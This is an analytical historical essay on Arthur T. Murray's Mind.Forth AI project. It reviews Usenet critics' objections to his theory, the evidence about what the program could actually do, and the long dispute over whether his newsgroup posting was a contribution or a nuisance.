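In *What AI Language?*, a May 1998 discussion of programming languages for AI, Murray (1998) assured his "detractors" that he would either create a genuine robot AI with Mind.Forth that year or go on to other things in life. He later dated the arrival of genuine AI to 2006, and he never went on to other things. By 1998, people had been arguing with him for at least thirteen years over whether he had a theory at all. They also disputed whether his program could think and whether he should keep posting about it.

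### Is it a theory?

The earliest surviving replies are to the nine-sentence tutorial that Murray posted to the newsgroup net.ai in January 1985. Don Steiny wrote that Noam Chomsky had argued against Murray's position in an excellent paper more than twenty years before. He presumably meant Chomsky's 1959 review of a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as learned responses to stimuli. Chomsky objected that people constantly produce and understand sentences they have never encountered before. The comparison with Skinner was reasonable, since Murray had opened the tutorial by calling the human mind "a stimulus-response system".

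Steiny's objection applied to only part of what Murray believed. The tutorial's last sentence put an abstract memory between stimulus and response, and by 1979 Murray had placed grammar there, which a strict behaviorist would not have done. But he had also written that the mind's memory starts as "a clean slate", whereas Chomsky held that children are born with much of the structure of language.

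In the code that Murray (2000) posted in the thread *Mind.Forth*, a routine called TABULARASA empties the memory, and the next one loads two sentences, "I know you" and "you see me". Murray wrote the rules for building sentences into the code from the start, so the program cannot show how a child acquires them.

Another reader, Paul Benjamin, called the tutorial "uninformed (perhaps facetious?)" but thought that newsgroups had to put up with such ideas. He thought the hard test of an idea in AI was a working program that embodied it, and said it would be extremely interesting to see one. Murray began writing one eight and a half years later, in July 1993. It left out vision, so it embodied only some of the theory.

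The most detailed objection came from David B. Held in September 2003, after Murray announced in *Standards in Artificial Intelligence* that he had updated his standards page. Held replied that a good theory should explain what people have observed and make nontrivial predictions, and that Murray's theory, from what he had skimmed, did neither. He compared it with ACT-R, a model of human thinking from Carnegie Mellon University. The ACT-R website listed papers that each proposed a detailed account of how the brain solves one problem. He thought Murray's model was too vague for anyone to build.

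Held said he would change his mind if Murray showed that his theory had predicted a new feature of intelligence, which experiments or observations of neurological patients then confirmed. He would also change his mind if Murray produced something at least as intelligent as the projects of the day.

Murray first answered with a list of web pages where people were coding the AI Mind, and repeated that AI "has been solved in theory". When Held pressed him, he conceded some points. Held had called the design brittle, and Murray agreed that it was "precariously brittle", but said someone had to build a brittle mind before cleverer people could make it robust. Held had also laughed at the numbering of concepts, which reminded him of ports on a server. Murray said the numbers stood in for bundles of nerve fibers and were a way "to start somewhere". He wrote "You've got me there" when asked whether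 an AI would have the same feeling as a person on seeing red.

Some of Murray's answers support Held's complaint. When Held asked how long-term memories form, Murray replied that it was probably "by the lapse of time", with short-term memory becoming long-term memory. This nearly restates the question and gives a researcher nothing to measure.

Yet the theory did suggest a prediction. In the same exchange, Murray wrote that a concept could rest on a "gang" of redundant fibers spread across the whole mind, which would protect it from loss. If so, a small brain injury should weaken many concepts slightly and seldom erase any one completely. Researchers could look for this in patients, as Held had suggested, but Murray did not pursue the idea. Other theories in which memories are spread widely would predict much the same thing, so confirming the prediction would not have supported his theory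 over those.

Murray's main defense was that the running program was an "existence proof". In mathematics, one example can prove that something exists, provided everyone agrees what counts as an example. Murray's critics did not agree that his program was an example of thinking. Even if they had, the program would have shown only that his mechanism could produce thought, and the human brain might still work differently.

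Murray also said little about rival theories. In 1998 he wrote that Mind.Forth differed from all previous attempts at AI because it had a "well developed Unified Theory of Cognition" behind it. Randolph Jones asked whether Murray meant that ACT-R and Soar, another well-known model of this kind, were not unified theories or were just not well developed. The archived discussion ends with that question.

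In his manual, Murray compared his approach to that of the Wright brothers, who he said worked out the theory of flight and then built the airplane. He thought that people who tried to build an AI without a theory would need luck to find one along the way. The comparison is awkward for him because the Wrights tested model wings in a wind tunnel and corrected the published figures for lift. Murray often adjusted his program, but he had no comparable measurements of minds.

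Developers built the most capable AI systems of 2026 without starting from a theory of mind. They trained neural networks, which contain billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text across enormous collections of writing, and then trained them further on tasks and on feedback about their answers. Researchers are still working out what happens inside these networks. Their success counts heavily against Murray's belief that a project needs a theory of mind to succeed, but it does not show that his account of the human mind is false, or that nobody could build an AI from such a theory. The machine he imagined in 1972, which would start with very little built in and take its order from the outside world, is closer to these systems than the program he wrote. In 2018 he was still adding knowledge by hand. He wrote that the built-in knowledge held one premise for logical inference,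 WOMEN HAVE A CHILD, and suggested more, such as "Doctors play golf". When he imagined a program that knew all of Wikipedia, he meant to build that knowledge in too, whereas the networks learned from the text.

### Did the program think?

Nearly all the surviving output comes from Murray himself, who had an incentive to choose good examples. In the modest sample in his manual, the user tells the program "cats eat fish" and then asks "what do cats eat", and the program prints CATS EAT FISH. It may well have found the answer by spreading activation, but a program that merely stored sentences and searched them would print the same thing. Murray also warns in the manual that, without new input, the program soon starts repeating itself.

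Two and a half years after his "True AI" announcement, Mentifex (2010) recorded an exchange with the program in *MindForth Programming Journal (MFPJ) jul30mfpj*. When he asked "who are you", it answered I AM ANDRU, and when he asked "who am i", it answered YOU ARE MAGIC. The program correctly exchanged "I" and "you" in both answers, which takes some care to program, but MAGIC is a strange description of the user. Murray explained that the program searched backwards for recent links between words, so it had most likely found the last word stored after "you are". He was so pleased with the change behind these answers that he wanted to upload the code almost immediately.

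The code gives some idea of how much the program understood. The 2000 version assigned parts of speech by position, labelling the first word of a sentence a noun, the second a verb and the third a noun. It instructed users to type a subject, a transitive verb and an object. If a user had typed "dogs rarely bark", it would have recorded "rarely" as a verb. Later versions had more grammar, but the manual still recommended three-word sentences in 2008.

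Murray was often frank about the faults. In an announcement that Whatcott passed on in 2005, Murray wrote that Mind.Forth had "long been plagued" by spurious associations, or false links between concepts. In April 2006, two months before the date he gave for the breakthrough, he wrote in *Links and Lurks* that the program contained too little knowledge for him to experiment properly with ways of preventing them. In 2016 he admitted that the old Mind.Forth had produced nonsense. This admission matters most because it covers versions he had already called True AI.

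Jeff Fox, who was working on the F21, a processor suited to Forth, probably gave the best-informed outside opinion. In *Re: academic freedom (The Mentifex Manifesto)*, Fox (1996) wrote that he had seen the REXX version but that his understanding of it was limited. He described it as a combination of neural networks and expert systems, with much of its knowledge written directly into the code and the rest "simply pattern matching and association". He still thought the program showed that the approach could model "methods of the mind", and he wondered whether his chip might run it well.

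Fox's message also confirms part of Murray's story. In the manual, Murray wrote that a maker of Forth chips, whom he called "foxie" (evidently a pun), gave him advice and later defended him against an attacker. The code of 2000 ends with thanks to Fox for his help. No such confirmation exists for Pushpinder Singh's e-mail or the robot-builder's visit to Seattle. The visit also appears in *Mindlink Brain to Robot*, but that is the project's own account. Neither story is implausible, but even in Murray's telling, the two men did not say that the program could think.

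Other people did work with the code. Graeme Dunbar, the engineer at the Robert Gordon University in Scotland who had been unable to compile it in March 2000, thanked Murray for a clean copy and said he would try it that evening (Dunbar, 2000). It is unclear whether he got it running. On the same day, Murray announced in *Re: Mind.Forth* (Mentifex, 2000) that Rick Boardman of NetBotics had translated the program into Visual Basic. The translation had exposed some minor errors in the original, which Murray had fixed. This was a useful check of the code's accuracy, but it did not show what the program achieved.

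Murray's list of other versions contained fewer programs than it appears to. In his 2003 reply to Held, he cited projects in nine programming languages, but he labelled five of the nine links as weblogs, one as "starter code" and one as a "first Perl module".

Around 2005, Frank J. Russo began writing his own version of the Forth program, and Murray linked to it from *MindForth Free AI Source Code for Robots*. According to the manual, Russo's version could send and receive e-mail and surf the web, and had abilities "far beyond" those of the original. His work is good evidence that another programmer found the code usable and worth extending. But a program can send e-mail without thinking, so these features don't show that the software thinks.

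The code is public, so a fair test would be easy to run. Someone other than Murray's supporters could choose one dated version and type in ten sentences like "cats eat fish", each with a different animal and food. If the program picked at random among the foods it had seen after EAT, it would match the animal to its food about one time in ten. With slosh-over, the effect Murray dated to 2006, it should be right nearly every time, which would show that his mechanism worked as he described.

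A plain list of the ten sentences would also get every answer right, so the tester would need a second round. The program would then have to produce new true statements, each following from two that had been typed in, and the list would score zero. The 2018 version did something like this when it asked whether Anna had a child, but it relied on the premise Murray had written in. The tester should therefore supply new premises and decide on a passing score beforehand. A pass would show simple reasoning, which is far from artificial general intelligence. No one seems to have published such a test.

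### A contribution or a nuisance?

Complaints about Murray's posting began with the first replies to his theory. In 1985 Gary Cottrell of the University of Rochester wished that net.ai had a moderator, so that hundreds of machines and their users would not have to endure "the ravings of such folks". Sidney Markowitz of MIT pointed out that Ken Laws already edited a moderated digest, and that readers could easily filter out everything else. Markowitz found the tutorial amusing and suggested that Laws include it as a humorous article.

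Murray's audience changed when he began posting to programming-language groups. In 2003, Held first complained that the announcement had nothing to do with C++. He was right, since it consisted of one sentence and a link. Held then called Murray a "crank" and "a crackpot of the highest order" and told him to stop wasting bandwidth until he had a model people could take seriously. He admitted that personal attacks were usually frowned upon but saw no harm in them here. Murray did not insult him in return, and at one point told him, "You're funny there!"

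Other readers had stopped arguing and made jokes instead. In July 2003, Aozotorp (2003), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) has been solved*, quoted Murray's website and joked about it. Murray replied by asking everyone to replace their traditional AI textbooks with his own, and mentioned what he called an expert review of his theory by Ben Goertzel. Pete Fenelon offered to define artificial intelligence as "something that behaves in a fashion completely unlike Arthur T Murray". The thread ran to dozens of messages, many of them jokes about acronyms and rabbit brains, but hardly any discussed Mind.Forth.

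By 2004, critics could warn newcomers about Murray by linking to an existing list of frequently asked questions (FAQ). Usenet groups used FAQs to save regular users from repeating themselves. When Murray posted to a Python group about writing an AI in that language, Erik Max Francis replied with only a link to a Mentifex FAQ and did not name its author.

The link provoked the warmest defense of Murray in these discussions, from threeseas (2004) in *Mind.py*. He called such pages "psuedo FAQs" and saw them as attempts to control what others thought of a person they probably didn't know. He suggested that Murray might really be trying to understand his own mind and write a program that mirrored it. He thought a person should only have to answer the question "Does the code run?" to post in a programming group, and that readers who disliked the posts could skip them.

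Threeseas defended Murray's right to post more than he defended Murray's ideas. He could not say he understood what Murray was "on about", and he doubted that a machine could ever have more than the illusion of intelligence. Whatcott was similarly friendly and recommended Mind.Forth as a possible "amusing conversation-piece" for a science museum or physics class. He had not tried it and planned to run his anti-virus software when he did.

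Murray believed that every newsgroup had a resident authority, and he blamed the hostility on that person. In the manual, he described a vicious personal attack on him by the "alpha male" of a robotics group in 1997, but added that the man was "a really cool guy, by the way".

Murray did receive some of the treatment he describes. On the Forth chip mailing list in 1996, Robert Jay Brown told him to go back to Atlantis and called his posts "New Age tripe". But Fox, who had more standing on that list than most, replied to Brown that posts about the project were welcome, though he agreed that the recent ones had contained very little factual information and asked for "more details and less hype". Benjamin had made a similar request in 1985. The people who knew the most about the subject were sometimes the most willing to listen, and they wanted something they could examine.

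Murray did eventually give them a great deal of code, and he answered questions about it. He also kept posting announcements that added little for readers in any particular group, which many people remembered. On LessWrong after his death, the user who had called him an "AI pest" wondered why he had been "such an AI crank". Another user was sad that he had not quite lived to see "the arrival of real AGI".
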